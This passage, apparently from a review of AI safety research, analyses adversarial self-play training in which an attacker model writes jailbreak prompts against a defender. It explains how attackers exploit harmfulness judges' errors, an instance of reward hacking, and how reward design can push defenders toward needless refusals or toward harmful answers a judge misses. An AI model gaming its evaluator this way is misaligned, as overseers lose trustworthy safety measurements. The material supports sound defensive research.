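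The runs in AdvGame's appendix vary the type and size of the judge, the attacker's use of reasoning, the choice of answers used to compare attacks, and the model that generates text during training. None restores opposed rewards or shared weights, so none isolates the effect of either. Paulus and colleagues conclude that their ablations establish the importance of actively training a separate attacker, but the relevant ablation compares training a separate attacker with keeping it frozen. This supports training the attacker but doesn't show whether the attacker needs its own weights.

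One of these runs suggests that AdvGame's two main changes, the swapped criteria and the separate models, are not enough by themselves. In the main versions, a running average of each model's recent weights generates the text used for training. When Paulus and colleagues used the current weights instead, the ASR rose from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak and from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench. Both results are worse than Self-RedTeam's, even though this run kept both changes.

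The systems discussed here fill three of the four possible combinations. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play is La Malfa and colleagues' alternative to Self-RedTeam.

| | Opposed game rewards | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Self-RedTeam | None |
| Separate trained weights | MAGIC, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play | AdvGame |

### Attackers that refuse to attack

If one set of weights plays both roles, training the defender to refuse harmful requests may also make the attacker refuse to write them. Paulus and colleagues give this as an example of a degenerate solution that weight sharing encourages. But an attacker can also refuse without weight sharing. Paulus and colleagues found that the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B would not write attacks, and Wen and colleagues saw a high refusal rate when they used it as a separate attacker. Paulus and colleagues were able to use the ordinary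 Qwen2.5-7B as an attacker without removing its safety training, which suggests that the problem depends heavily on the starting model.

The reward determines whether training corrects attacker refusal. Suppose the attacker receives a harmful seed and outputs a correctly formatted refusal, and the defender gives that text a harmless reply. In Self-RedTeam, with all reward sizes set to 1, the attacker earns −2. It would earn 0 for a faithful attack that the defender refuses, so the reward discourages the attacker from refusing.

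In MAGIC, by contrast, the rewards can favor an attacker that refuses to attack. The refusal term depends on the seed, so when the attacker refuses a harmful seed, the defender loses points for not refusing the harmless text it receives. Excluding the format bonus, the attacker's reward is −0.5 for refusing to attack, −1.5 for a real attack that the defender refuses, and 1.5 for a successful attack. If the defender refuses in every failed attack, attacking gives a higher average reward than refusing only when more than a third of attacks succeed. Wen and colleagues first train the attacker on examples of rewritten prompts, which makes it less likely to refuse from the start.

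In AdvGame, a prompt that is unfaithful to its seed can never beat a faithful one, so a refusal loses to any faithful attack. If both of the attacker's prompts are refusals, the judge has no preference and training skips the seed, so an attacker that always refused would never learn to stop refusing. For its Llama experiments, AdvGame uses an abliterated model as the attacker and keeps the safety-trained model as the defender.

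Shared weights rule out that arrangement, because removing the safety training for one role removes it for the other. Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam from both the safety-trained and the abliterated versions of Llama. After training, the safety-trained version had an ASR of 0.214 on WildJailbreak and complied with 93.6% of the benign prompts. The abliterated version, described earlier, ended with a slightly higher ASR and complied with far fewer benign prompts. Starting with a more willing attacker did not produce a better defender, though the abliterated defender also had much more to learn.

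The attacker's refusals matter less if the attacker is only there to train the defender. The first of those two runs supports this, since the defender's ASR fell by 68% even though Llama tends to refuse to play the attacker. Frequent refusals still waste training rounds and leave the defender with fewer disguised requests to practise on.

Paulus and colleagues also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks with the right instructions will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. The risk is real because users of a shared model could give it the attacker's instructions. But "necessarily" seems too strong, because the model can behave differently under different instructions, and Self-RedTeam's defenders do become safer on the standard tests.

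### Do shared weights drift towards agreement?

Wen and colleagues say that weight sharing inevitably causes conflicts between the two roles' updates. La Malfa and colleagues develop the argument mathematically. Let $\theta$ be the shared weights, $\pi_\theta$ the model, and $r$ the defender's reward, so that the attacker receives $-r$. The combined update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A))\big].$$

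The first part changes the probability of the defender's answer, and the second changes the probability of the attacker's prompt. When the defender resists an attack, $r$ is positive, so the answer becomes more likely and the prompt less likely. When an attack succeeds, $r$ is negative, so the harmful answer becomes less likely and the prompt more likely.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict because they act on the same weights. The model learns to avoid prompts that it already withstands but doesn't discover stronger ones, and both roles settle into a weak compromise, which they call self-consistency. In this degenerate outcome, the model would appear safe because its own attacks had become easy to resist.

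The directions of these changes don't establish the collapse, since two separate models trained with opposed rewards would make the same ones. What sharing adds is interference. Write $g_D$ for the defender's part of the update and $g_A$ for the attacker's. After a small defender step of size $\eta$, the attacker's average reward changes by approximately

$$\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_D - \lVert g_D \rVert^2).$$

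The second term is the attacker's ordinary loss when the defender improves, and it would be there with separate weights. The first term exists only because the weights are shared. If the two parts point in similar directions, the defender's step also makes the attacker stronger. If they point in opposite directions, it makes the attacker weaker. (La Malfa and colleagues write the whole effect as a product of the two players' full gradients. By their own definitions those gradients are exact opposites, so that product can never be positive.)

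The argument describes how training could go wrong, but it doesn't determine the sign or size of the interference. Those have to be measured in experiments, which La Malfa and colleagues don't do. Their notation also leaves out the instructions that tell the model which role to play. Those instructions allow the same weights to produce different behaviour in the attacker and defender roles.

Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and trains a separate adapter for each role. The adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a trainable correction to each chosen weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer parameters than the matrix it corrects. In ABS, the adapters add roughly 1% to 3% to the model's size. ABS keeps Self-RedTeam's game, instructions and judge.

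La Malfa and colleagues then tested the trained attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer gave substantive harmful help.

| Attacker | Defender | ASR, 3B models | ASR, 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Original Qwen2.5 | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Original Qwen2.5 | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6% | 6% |

The first two rows are the better test of attacker strength, because both attackers face the same defender. The ABS attacker is clearly stronger there, although 100 requests give only a rough estimate of the gap. Its prompts are also much longer, averaging 251 tokens at 7B compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the results, the Self-RedTeam attacker at 3B often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack. Part of the gap therefore comes from its failure to carry out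 the task.

The last two rows show cross-play, where each attacker faces the other system's defender. La Malfa and colleagues conclude from these results that the shared-weight defender is markedly more permissive. But both the attacker and the defender change between the two rows, so the stronger ABS attacker could account for much of the difference.

ABS defenders show little advantage on the standard safety tests in the larger models. On WildJailbreak, ABS has a lower ASR than Self-RedTeam at 3B (0.721 against 0.885) but a higher one at 7B (0.756 against 0.726) and 14B (0.706 against 0.661). On HarmBench, the two tie at 7B and Self-RedTeam does better at 14B. Stronger attackers did not reliably produce stronger defenders, though ABS came close to Self-RedTeam while training far fewer parameters.

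Even the 3B advantage is uncertain, because the Self-RedTeam baseline is much weaker than in the original paper. Liu and colleagues report that training reduced the 3B model's ASR on WildJailbreak from 0.866 to 0.539, while La Malfa and colleagues report a fall from 0.949 to only 0.885. Differences in the test setup could explain some of the gap, but an unusually weak baseline would make ABS look better.

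ABS comes closer than AdvGame to isolating the effect of weight sharing, because it keeps the opposed rewards. But it also replaces full training with small adapters on a frozen model. A direct test would compare two separate adapters against one shared adapter of the same total size, with the rest of the training unchanged.

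## How errors of the harmfulness judge become winning moves

The players' rewards come from a judge's labels, whether those rewards are opposed or separate. Developers usually choose a judge for its accuracy on a test set, but an accurate judge can still provide a poor reward signal, because the test set is fixed while the attacker keeps changing its prompts to raise its reward. If the judge consistently labels some kind of harmless text as harmful, prompts that produce that text earn as much reward as real attacks, and the attacker learns to write more of them.

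### A judge with 2% false alarms

Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but also labels 2% of harmless answers harmful. The defender is already fairly safe and answers 1% of the attacker's prompts harmfully. Out of 10,000 prompts, 100 draw a harmful answer, and the judge mislabels 198 of the 9,900 harmless answers. The attacker is therefore rewarded for 298 prompts, 66% of which are false successes, even though the judge was right about 98% of the answers.

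The judge becomes a less reliable source of reward as the defender improves, because a larger share of the rewards are false. If the defender failed half the time, the same judge would produce 100 false successes and 5,000 real ones, so only 2% of the rewards would be false. If the defender failed 0.1% of the time, 95% would be false.

All of this is before the attacker has learned anything. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the formula for the best attacker under a KL penalty:

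$$\pi_A(y_A) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_A)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar{r}(y_A)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\bar{r}(y_A)$ is the average reward that the prompt $y_A$ earns, and $\beta$ is the size of the penalty. If the reward is 1 when the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is about 0.22, a prompt that always earns the reward becomes 100 times more likely relative to one that never does, while a prompt that earns it half the time becomes 10 times more likely.

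That difference favours false alarms, because a real attack may work only some of the time, while a refusal that the judge misreads may come out nearly the same every time. The last column of the table assumes that 200 of the original 10,000 prompts each draw a harmful answer half the time, which gives the same starting failure rate of 1%.

| | Before training | After, if real attacks always work | After, if real attacks work half the time |
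|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge labels harmful | 3.0% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Answers that are harmful | 1.0% | 25.3% | 3.2% |
| False share of rewarded attacks | 66% | 66% | 95% |
| False alarms among harmless answers | 2% | 67% | 65% |

In the last column, the attack success rate is 66% according to the judge's labels, while the true rate is 3.2%. The judge has not changed, but it now mislabels 63% of the answers it receives.

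The calculation assumes that the judge repeats its mistakes. A trained classifier's errors depend on the text, so the attacker can find them and exploit them repeatedly. If the judge instead mislabelled a random 2% of harmless answers, regardless of content, no prompt could raise that rate, and the attacker could gain only by finding real failures.

Judges make several kinds of error:

- They label a harmless answer harmful, even when it is a plain refusal.
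- They count a vague, incoherent or wrong answer as a successful attack.
- They mistake a sensitive topic for harm.
- They label a harmful answer harmless.

### Refusals that scored as toxic

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) saw attackers exploit the judge's false alarms and then changed the judge. Their attacker was a small GPT-2 model, rewarded for natural-sounding prompts that drew toxic answers. For two targets without safety training, GPT-2 and Dolly, they used a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model. For safety-trained targets, they used Llama Guard, a language model trained to label conversations safe or unsafe.

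An appendix shows why. Lee and colleagues trained an attacker against the safety-trained Llama-2-7b-chat with the RoBERTa classifier as the judge. It learned to write prompts that the model refused and the classifier scored as toxic anyway. The appendix prints four examples, all refusals:

| Example | RoBERTa classifier | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
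| 4 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

Any score above 0.5 counts as a successful attack. Both classifiers receive the prompt along with the answer, so a hostile prompt alone may have raised the RoBERTa score, whatever the model replied.

The gap is even larger in the reward, which, with the settings used, raises the toxicity score to the tenth power. If every sampled answer scored 0.90, the toxicity part of the reward would be about 0.35 out of 1, compared with almost zero if every answer scored 0.02. Two other reinforcement learning methods exploited the RoBERTa classifier in the same way, so the training algorithm was not the cause.

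The base rates in the calculation above may explain why Lee and colleagues could keep the RoBERTa classifier for GPT-2 and Dolly. Those models produce toxic text fairly readily, so real successes could outnumber false positives. When the target model refuses almost everything, most of the attacker's apparent successes are false positives.

Lee and colleagues report that using Llama Guard as the reward mitigated the problem. But four selected examples can't establish a false-alarm rate for either judge, and Llama Guard also scored the attacks it had helped train. The appendix is good evidence that the RoBERTa reward failed, but weaker evidence that Llama Guard worked.

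### When neither label fits

In an earlier experiment on falsehood rather than harm, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how far a classifier's labels shifted under attack. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, they trained an attacker to make GPT-3 produce false statements. They trained one of their reward classifiers on an existing collection of about 11,500 true and false claims. On held-out claims, it correctly classified 78% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones.

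This classifier labelled 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements false, although human labellers found only 22% of them false by common knowledge. After the attacker was trained, the classifier labelled 95% of the completions false, but they showed no apparent tendency to be untruthful. The prompts and completions tended to be toxic and to describe violent events without making any claim that could be true or false. The classifier had only two labels, so it had to label such text either true or false, and the attacker found text that the classifier labelled false.

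Casper and colleagues then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither. On its validation set, the classifier trained on these labels correctly identified 90% of the true statements, but only 44% of the false ones and 19% of those that were neither. It still made a better reward. The share of text it labelled false rose from 30% to 74% under attack, and the completions dealt with political subjects that misinformation often targets.

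The two classifiers' accuracies come from different test sets and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a developer who picked the reward by accuracy alone would have picked the wrong classifier. The classifier that made the better reward was trained on the target model's own output and had a label for text that was neither true nor false.

The source of the labels mattered too. When ChatGPT labelled the same statements, it agreed with only about a quarter of the "false" labels people had given. Classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels again rewarded attacks that did not appear to elicit falsehoods.

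These conclusions about truthfulness rest largely on how the completions read. Even the better classifier's examples are often garbled, so its success was relative.

### Answers that help nobody

A judge may correctly detect that the defender did not refuse but wrongly count the attack as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack whose inventors had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4, and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

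Across 37 attack methods, those that were best at preventing refusals also tended to make the model less capable. This pattern appeared in two tests that kept refusals out of the measurement. In one, Dolphin, a model without safety training, answered harmful requests rewritten by each method. In the other, GPT-4o answered harmless multiple-choice questions rewritten the same way. A judge that checks only for refusal therefore tends to give the highest rewards to the attacks that most reduce the model's capability.

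Souly and colleagues also tested nine automatic judges against the median rating of five human labellers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The labellers rated 1,361 answers to harmful requests, drawn from four models and 17 attack methods. Most of the judges gave the attacks higher scores than the labellers did.

| Judge | Average score for harmless answers | Average error on answers with some harm | Rank correlation with people |
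|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.65 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the answer is a refusal | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.29 |
| PICT, a prompt asking about a given category of harm | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 Judge, a prompt asking how harmful the answer is | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge, a prompt asking about breaches of guidelines | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 0.02 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
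| HarmBench classifier | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

In the first column of figures, the values for the moderation API and the two StrongREJECT judges come from the paper. The other six are estimates based on the published averages, which imply that people found some harm in about 24% of the answers.

The search for refusal phrases gives only a yes or a no, so its 0.65 means it counted about 65% of harmless answers as successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier did so for about 4%. That rate is good on a test set, but if it held against a defender that gives harmful answers to only 1% of attacks, about 80% of the rewarded attacks would be false positives.

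For training, the correlations in the last column may matter more than the average scores. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a judge would do no damage by overrating every answer by the same amount, but it would by putting the answers in the wrong order. A correlation of 1 means the judge ranks the attack methods as people do, and −1 means it ranks them in the reverse order. Three of the judges have negative correlations, so they tend to rank the less harmful methods higher. These rankings compare whole methods against one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they are only a rough guide to how a judge would rank answers within a GRPO group.

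StrongREJECT's rubric avoids rewarding empty answers by multiplying two parts:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

The term "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. Incoherent answers and refusals both get zero reward.

All of these figures are error rates on attacks that were not optimised against the judge, so they describe the start of training. The attacker's search can be expected to raise them. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* reports that this also happened with a much newer judge, Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, which supplied the attacker's reward in one run. The reward kept rising while the prompts lost the intent of their seed requests. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the judge, which gave high rewards even when the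 prompts did not reliably draw harmful answers. The evidence is one training curve and one example.

Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", which earns the attacker half the reward for "unsafe". An attacker that always gets a borderline answer therefore earns as much as one that gets a clearly harmful answer half the time.

### Sensitive topics

Yun and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 as the judge, and some of the attacks they print look harmless. These include a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, a request for the laws against assault in Spain, and a request for ways to keep other people off one's network. Llama Guard 2 classifies all three as "specialized advice".

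Yun and colleagues do not call these errors, and they may not be errors under Llama Guard 2's rules, because the category covers any answer containing specialised financial, medical or legal advice. A judge can therefore apply its rules correctly and still reward attacks that expose no problem a developer would want to fix.

*Active Attacks* collects prompts that score well and repeatedly trains the target to refuse them. If a harmless question scores well because of a judge error, the target is trained to refuse that too. The trained models withstood 99.71% of attacks on average, but an attack counts as withstood whenever Llama Guard 2 scores the exchange as safe, so refusing to discuss tetanus would improve the result. The models' scores on six tests of general ability barely changed, but those tests do not measure refusals of harmless questions.

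In attacker-defender training, the reward can teach the same lesson. With the reward sizes in MAGIC, a harmless answer to a benign request earns the defender 1.5 if the judge labels it correctly and −0.5 if the judge labels it harmful. A refusal earns 0.5. If the judge raises a false alarm on a fraction $a$ of the answers to some kind of question, answering earns an average of

$$1.5(1-a) - 0.5a = 1.5 - 2a.$$

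Refusing earns more reward than answering once the judge's false-alarm rate $a$ exceeds one half. A judge with 2% false alarms overall is far below that level, but it may exceed it on a few kinds of question, and an attacker whose reward is opposed to the defender's has an incentive to ask those questions more often.

Refusing does not help the defender if the judge also mislabels refusals, as the RoBERTa classifier did. The defender can then improve its score only by finding wording the judge accepts, which is unrelated to safety.

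### Harm that the judge misses

When the judge misses harm, the defender can give harmful answers without losing reward. Suppose the defender answers 1% of prompts harmfully and the judge misses a tenth of those answers. If training removes every harmful answer that the judge catches and none that it misses, the true failure rate falls to 0.1%. The rate measured by the same judge falls to zero, because it misses all the remaining failures.

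The size of the incentive depends on the rest of the reward. In Self-RedTeam, with all reward sizes set to 1, if the judge labels a prompt harmful but mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the defender earns 1. A refusal earns 3, so the defender still does better by refusing. If the judge labels the prompt harmless too, the incentive reverses, with the harmful answer earning 3 and a refusal only 1. Both errors could easily occur together, because the same classifier labels the prompt and the answer, and a disguise that works on one may also work on the other.

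The attacker scores −2 in that case. It loses points on the harm and refusal terms, and on faithfulness because its harmful seed appears to have become a benign prompt. The reward thus steers the attacker away from disguises that fool the judge completely, so the defender gets little practice against them and learns to comply with the few it does encounter.

MAGIC's reward is less exposed to this combination because its refusal term depends on the seed, so refusing a harmful seed still earns a higher reward than a harmful answer the judge misses. AdvGame is more exposed in one respect, since it scores a good deflection above a refusal, so a harmful answer misclassified as a good deflection would also score above a refusal.

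A judge with a low false-alarm rate can still miss much of the harm. In the comparison by Souly and colleagues, the moderation API gave harmless answers the lowest average score of all nine judges. On answers in which people found some harm, its average error was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, by far the worst. Used as a reward, it would seldom credit the attacker for harmless answers, but it would often let the defender give harmful ones without penalty.

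Qwen3Guard also misses some attacks when it filters incoming prompts, a different task from judging answers. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* reports that its own filter stopped 99.61% of attacks and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard by 14.13%. If that difference is in percentage points, Qwen3Guard missed roughly one attack in seven.

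The experiments described here found attackers exploiting a judge, but no defender that learned to give harmful answers its judge missed. This may be because refusing is easier to learn and, in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, usually earns a higher reward.

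## Choosing and strengthening the judge

How easily the players can exploit a judge depends on its accuracy, what it reads and what it returns. Guard classifiers such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard learn a definition of harm from labelled conversations. Other systems give written instructions to a general-purpose language model. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues) uses such a model to score each answer against a usage policy. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses one to answer a yes-or-no question written for each attack. AdvGame's judge compares two answers.

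| Judge | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, in Self-RedTeam | Rewritten prompt and answer | Three yes-or-no labels |
| Qwen3Guard, in MAGIC | Prompt and answer | Safe, controversial or unsafe, and whether the answer is a refusal |
| Rubric judge, in ARES | Prompt and answer | A score from 0 to 5 |
| Yes-or-no question, at OpenAI | Answer | The probability of "yes" |
| Pairwise judge, in AdvGame | Seed request and two answers | The better answer |

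A disguise can mislead a judge that reads the attacker's prompt. AdvGame's judge reads the seed request instead, so the disguise can affect its verdict only through the defender's answer. This judge also doesn't decide whether the request was harmful. When judging deflection, for example, it is instructed to apply the same standard to any request, even one for a cake recipe. The seed's label then determines whether deflecting or complying wins. This makes the judge's task easier, but the outcome is reliable only if the seed is labeled correctly and the attacker's prompt still makes the same request.

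When a judge follows a rubric, the rubric's wording determines what counts as safe. ARES gives the safe score of 0 only to a complete refusal. A vague answer that engages with the request a little scores 1, which counts as unsafe. AdvGame scores a good deflection well above a refusal. The same deflection could therefore earn a top score in AdvGame and count as unsafe in ARES, even when both judges apply their instructions correctly.

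The yes-or-no questions are much narrower. A language model writes each attack goal along with a test for it, such as whether the text urges daily exercise. An answer that only touches on a sensitive subject would fail a more specific test, which should exclude many of the false successes that a general harm classifier rewards. The reward is the probability the judge gives to "yes", so it can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. However, the attacker can also earn more by raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99, even if the answer gets no worse.

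### Scoring "controversial" answers

Qwen3Guard labels borderline answers "controversial", and developers must decide how much that label should count. Wen and colleagues score it the same as "unsafe". *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* gives the attacker half a point for it.

Suppose the attacker writes four prompts for one seed, and the answers get the labels in the first column below. The other columns show the scores that GRPO would use for the update if only the harm label counted. The scores in the last column follow a hypothetical rule that ignores borderline answers.

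| Label of the answer | Controversial counts as harmful | Controversial earns half a point | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Safe | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Controversial | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Unsafe | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.7 |

Under MAGIC's rule, the attacker earns nothing extra for going beyond a borderline answer. Suppose one prompt draws a borderline answer 60% of the time and another draws a clearly harmful answer 40% of the time. If a harmful verdict is worth 1 point, the first prompt averages 0.6 points under MAGIC's rule and the second averages 0.4. Under the half-point rule, the second prompt scores higher because the first averages only 0.3. The half-point rule still rewards partial progress, which is useful when none of the attacks fully succeeds.

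The strict rule removes the defender's option of giving answers that stop just short of "unsafe". But it also penalizes some answers to benign questions about sensitive subjects. With MAGIC's reward sizes, such an answer earns −0.5 if the judge labels it controversial, while a refusal earns 0.5, so the defender learns to refuse.

If "controversial" instead gave the defender a harm term of 0, halfway between the two extremes, a borderline answer to a benign seed would earn 0.5, the same as a refusal, so the defender would have no reason to prefer refusing. On a harmful seed, the defender would still do better to refuse, earning 1.5 rather than the −0.5 for a borderline answer.

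### Comparing two answers side by side

Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because earlier work found that language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring them accurately. Under their published instructions, the judge still reasons about both answers and scores each from 0 to 10, but training uses only which answer won.

Scoring both answers together can cancel some errors. Suppose a judge's score is the answer's quality $q$ plus a severity $b$ that varies from one call to the next. If a single call scores both answers, the severity drops out of the difference:

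$$(q_1 + b) - (q_2 + b) = q_1 - q_2.$$

If the judge scores two answers in separate calls, the difference between their scores also includes $b_1 - b_2$, the difference between the two calls' offsets, which can reverse the order of answers of similar quality. Scoring both answers in one call cancels the offset but not the errors that come from the answers themselves. If the judge overrates a polite tone, the more polite answer has an advantage whether the answers are scored together or separately.

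An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B compared the two methods, which differed only in whether the judge saw the answers together. In the pointwise version, the judge scored each answer separately and the higher score decided the winner, so both versions trained on winners and losers. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts found online. Arena-Hard has a language model judge the answers to difficult requests, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

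| Test | Original model | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, adversarial, ASR | 31.6 | 4.7 | 14.1 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial, ASR | 69.6 | 8.5 | 30.8 |
| DAN, ASR | 36.3 | 10.3 | 20.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 61.3 | 56.3 |
| IFBench | 29.4 | 30.7 | 29.2 |

The pointwise defender was still safer than the original model, but its ASR was two to four times the pairwise defender's. It also did worse on both tests of usefulness.

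The training curves suggested the opposite, since both players earned higher validation rewards under the pointwise judge. Paulus and colleagues call this misleading because each run's validation rewards came from a different judge. They take the combination of high rewards and poor test results as evidence that pointwise judging is easier to exploit. That may be right, but a noisy judge that scores generously would produce the same pattern without any exploitation. Scoring both trained defenders' answers with both judges would help separate these explanations.

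Paulus and colleagues add that they are "not claiming that this universally holds" and that better reward models might partly solve the problem. Their results with GRPO give a reason for caution, because the pairwise judge improved safety but noticeably reduced usefulness. They therefore used the pointwise judge in the version they reported as AdvGame-GRPO.

That choice also affects how to read the comparison between their algorithms. The DPO version has a much lower ASR than AdvGame-GRPO, which Paulus and colleagues attribute to preference training combined with the pairwise judge. When the DPO version uses the pointwise judge, as GRPO does, most of its advantage disappears. Their ASRs are almost equal on HarmBench (14.1 and 14.9), while GRPO's is lower on WildJailbreak (22.3 against 30.8) and DPO's is lower on DAN (20.7 against 31.7). The judge may therefore explain more of the difference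 than the training algorithm does.

Rewards during training also rose when a 7B model replaced the 32B judge. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the players may have been exploiting weaknesses in the smaller model.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with group size. Two answers require one comparison, but comparing every pair in a GRPO group of eight requires 28. Scoring the eight answers separately takes eight calls.

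### Training the judge alongside the players

An attacker can exploit a fixed judge's errors throughout training. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the judge a third player. It uses GRPO to train three separate copies of a Qwen3 model in turn, first the attacker, then the defender and then the judge.

The judge sorts answers into three classes. An unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a simple refusal earns 0, and a safe answer with useful guidance earns 1. To train the judge, Tan and colleagues collect the prompts and answers from the attacker's phase, including answers from several models other than the defender. A group of safety models labels each answer safe or unsafe, and a second group decides whether it is useful. They then train the judge to give the majority label.

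This keeps the judge's training data close to the text it has to label. Casper and colleagues found something similar with a fixed classifier, which gave a better reward after training on the target model's own output. In TriPlay-RL, however, the attacker can keep exploiting an error during its own phase until the judge's next turn.

The judge's accuracy on a test set of 3,000 examples rose for every model size:

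| Size of the judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8B | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14B | 97.0% | 98.2% |

The jump between 8B and 14B is surprisingly large for models from one family, and Tan and colleagues don't explain it in their discussion of the results. The test set is probably also easier than the judge's real task. It contains only examples on which two labelling methods agreed, which removes many borderline cases, and the answers come from the ordinary Qwen3-8B rather than from the latest round of training. The result shows that the judge became better at labelling, but it doesn't establish the "strong resistance to reward hacking" claimed in the paper. Establishing that would require testing the judge on attacks trained against it.

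The defenders became safer. Over ten rounds, the 14B defender's ASR on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. But Tan and colleagues don't compare this with a run that keeps the judge fixed while the other two players train. The 14B judge began at 97% accuracy, so a fixed judge might have done nearly as well. The 4B judge was still wrong on 44% of the test set after training, yet the 4B defender's ASR also fell, so a defender can apparently learn something from a very inaccurate judge.

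Tan and colleagues aim for almost no manual annotation, so the judge learns from the labelling models rather than directly from human labels. These models keep the judge from simply agreeing with whatever the attacker has learned to produce, but the judge also learns any mistake that most of them share. Tan and colleagues warn that such errors may grow over repeated rounds and call for external validation in high-stakes uses. One option would be to have people label a small sample from each round, and to reject any update to the judge that lowers its agreement with their labels.

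### Repairing the reward model before the defender

ARES repairs the judge before using it to train the defender. The judge is a reward model, a language model trained on pairs of answers to score the better one higher. If it scores a harmful answer above a safe one, further training makes the defender worse.

Liang and colleagues search for these errors with a language model called the Safety Mentor. It isn't trained as an attacker, but it chooses more often the types of prompt that have already worked. For every prompt, it also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. This allows ARES to test the reward model on harmful text that the defender might never produce by itself. A separate rubric judge checks the defender's own answer. The results determine what needs repair:

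| What goes wrong | What ARES retrains |
|---|---|
| The reward model gives the Safety Mentor's harmful answer a high score | Reward model |
| The defender answers harmfully and the reward model gives a low score | Defender |
| The defender answers harmfully and the reward model gives a high score | Both |

The reward model trains on pairs of harmful and safe answers from the first and third cases. Liang and colleagues mix in general data and harmless requests that models tend to refuse, so that the reward model doesn't simply learn to prefer refusals. The defender then trains with a variant of GRPO on the prompts that defeated it, using the repaired reward model.

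The repaired model's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8% on one adversarial test in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Its scores for chat and reasoning barely changed. Its accuracy on harmless XSTest prompts fell from 95.2% to 93.4%, so the repair made it slightly more likely to favour refusals where an answer was appropriate.

Before the safety repair, the defender, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 75% of HarmBench prompts safely. Training only the defender, with the original reward model, raised this to 86%, and repairing the reward model first raised it to 95%. Wrongful refusals on XSTest rose from 7% to 9% with the original reward model and to 10% with the repaired one.

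The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the defender-only version used 3,000 attack prompts and the full version used 4,000. The difference in data probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, since the full version reached 91% on HarmBench with only 2,000 examples. The comparison is better evidence for repairing the judge than TriPlay-RL provides, although it comes from one small defender.

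Liang and colleagues also checked the rubric judge against three security researchers, who labelled 100 exchanges from the search phase. The researchers agreed with every "safe" verdict and with 96% of the "unsafe" ones. The sample is small. If 50 of the exchanges had "safe" verdicts, for example, the true error rate among such verdicts could still be about 6%, even though the researchers found no errors.

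The researchers followed the judge's own rubric, so their agreement with the judge shows that it applied the rubric as people would, but not that a vague or deflecting answer should count as unsafe. No one in this study checked the reward model's scores, even though those scores were used to train the defender. Liang and colleagues argue that using a different judge for the search breaks any circular dependence between finding failures and repairing them. The separation helps, but the rubric judge still helps to select the training data and measures the defender's safety at the end.

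A second search on the repaired system found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. The search used the same general method, so it is weak evidence of how well the reward model would resist an attacker that trains against it for thousands of steps.

### When combining judges helps

Combining judges is an older idea. When training an attacker to draw out unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues averaged the probability of "yes" to the question written for that attack with a score from OpenAI's moderation API, which detects violations of a general policy. An attack therefore earned the full reward only if the answer met the specific goal and broke the policy.

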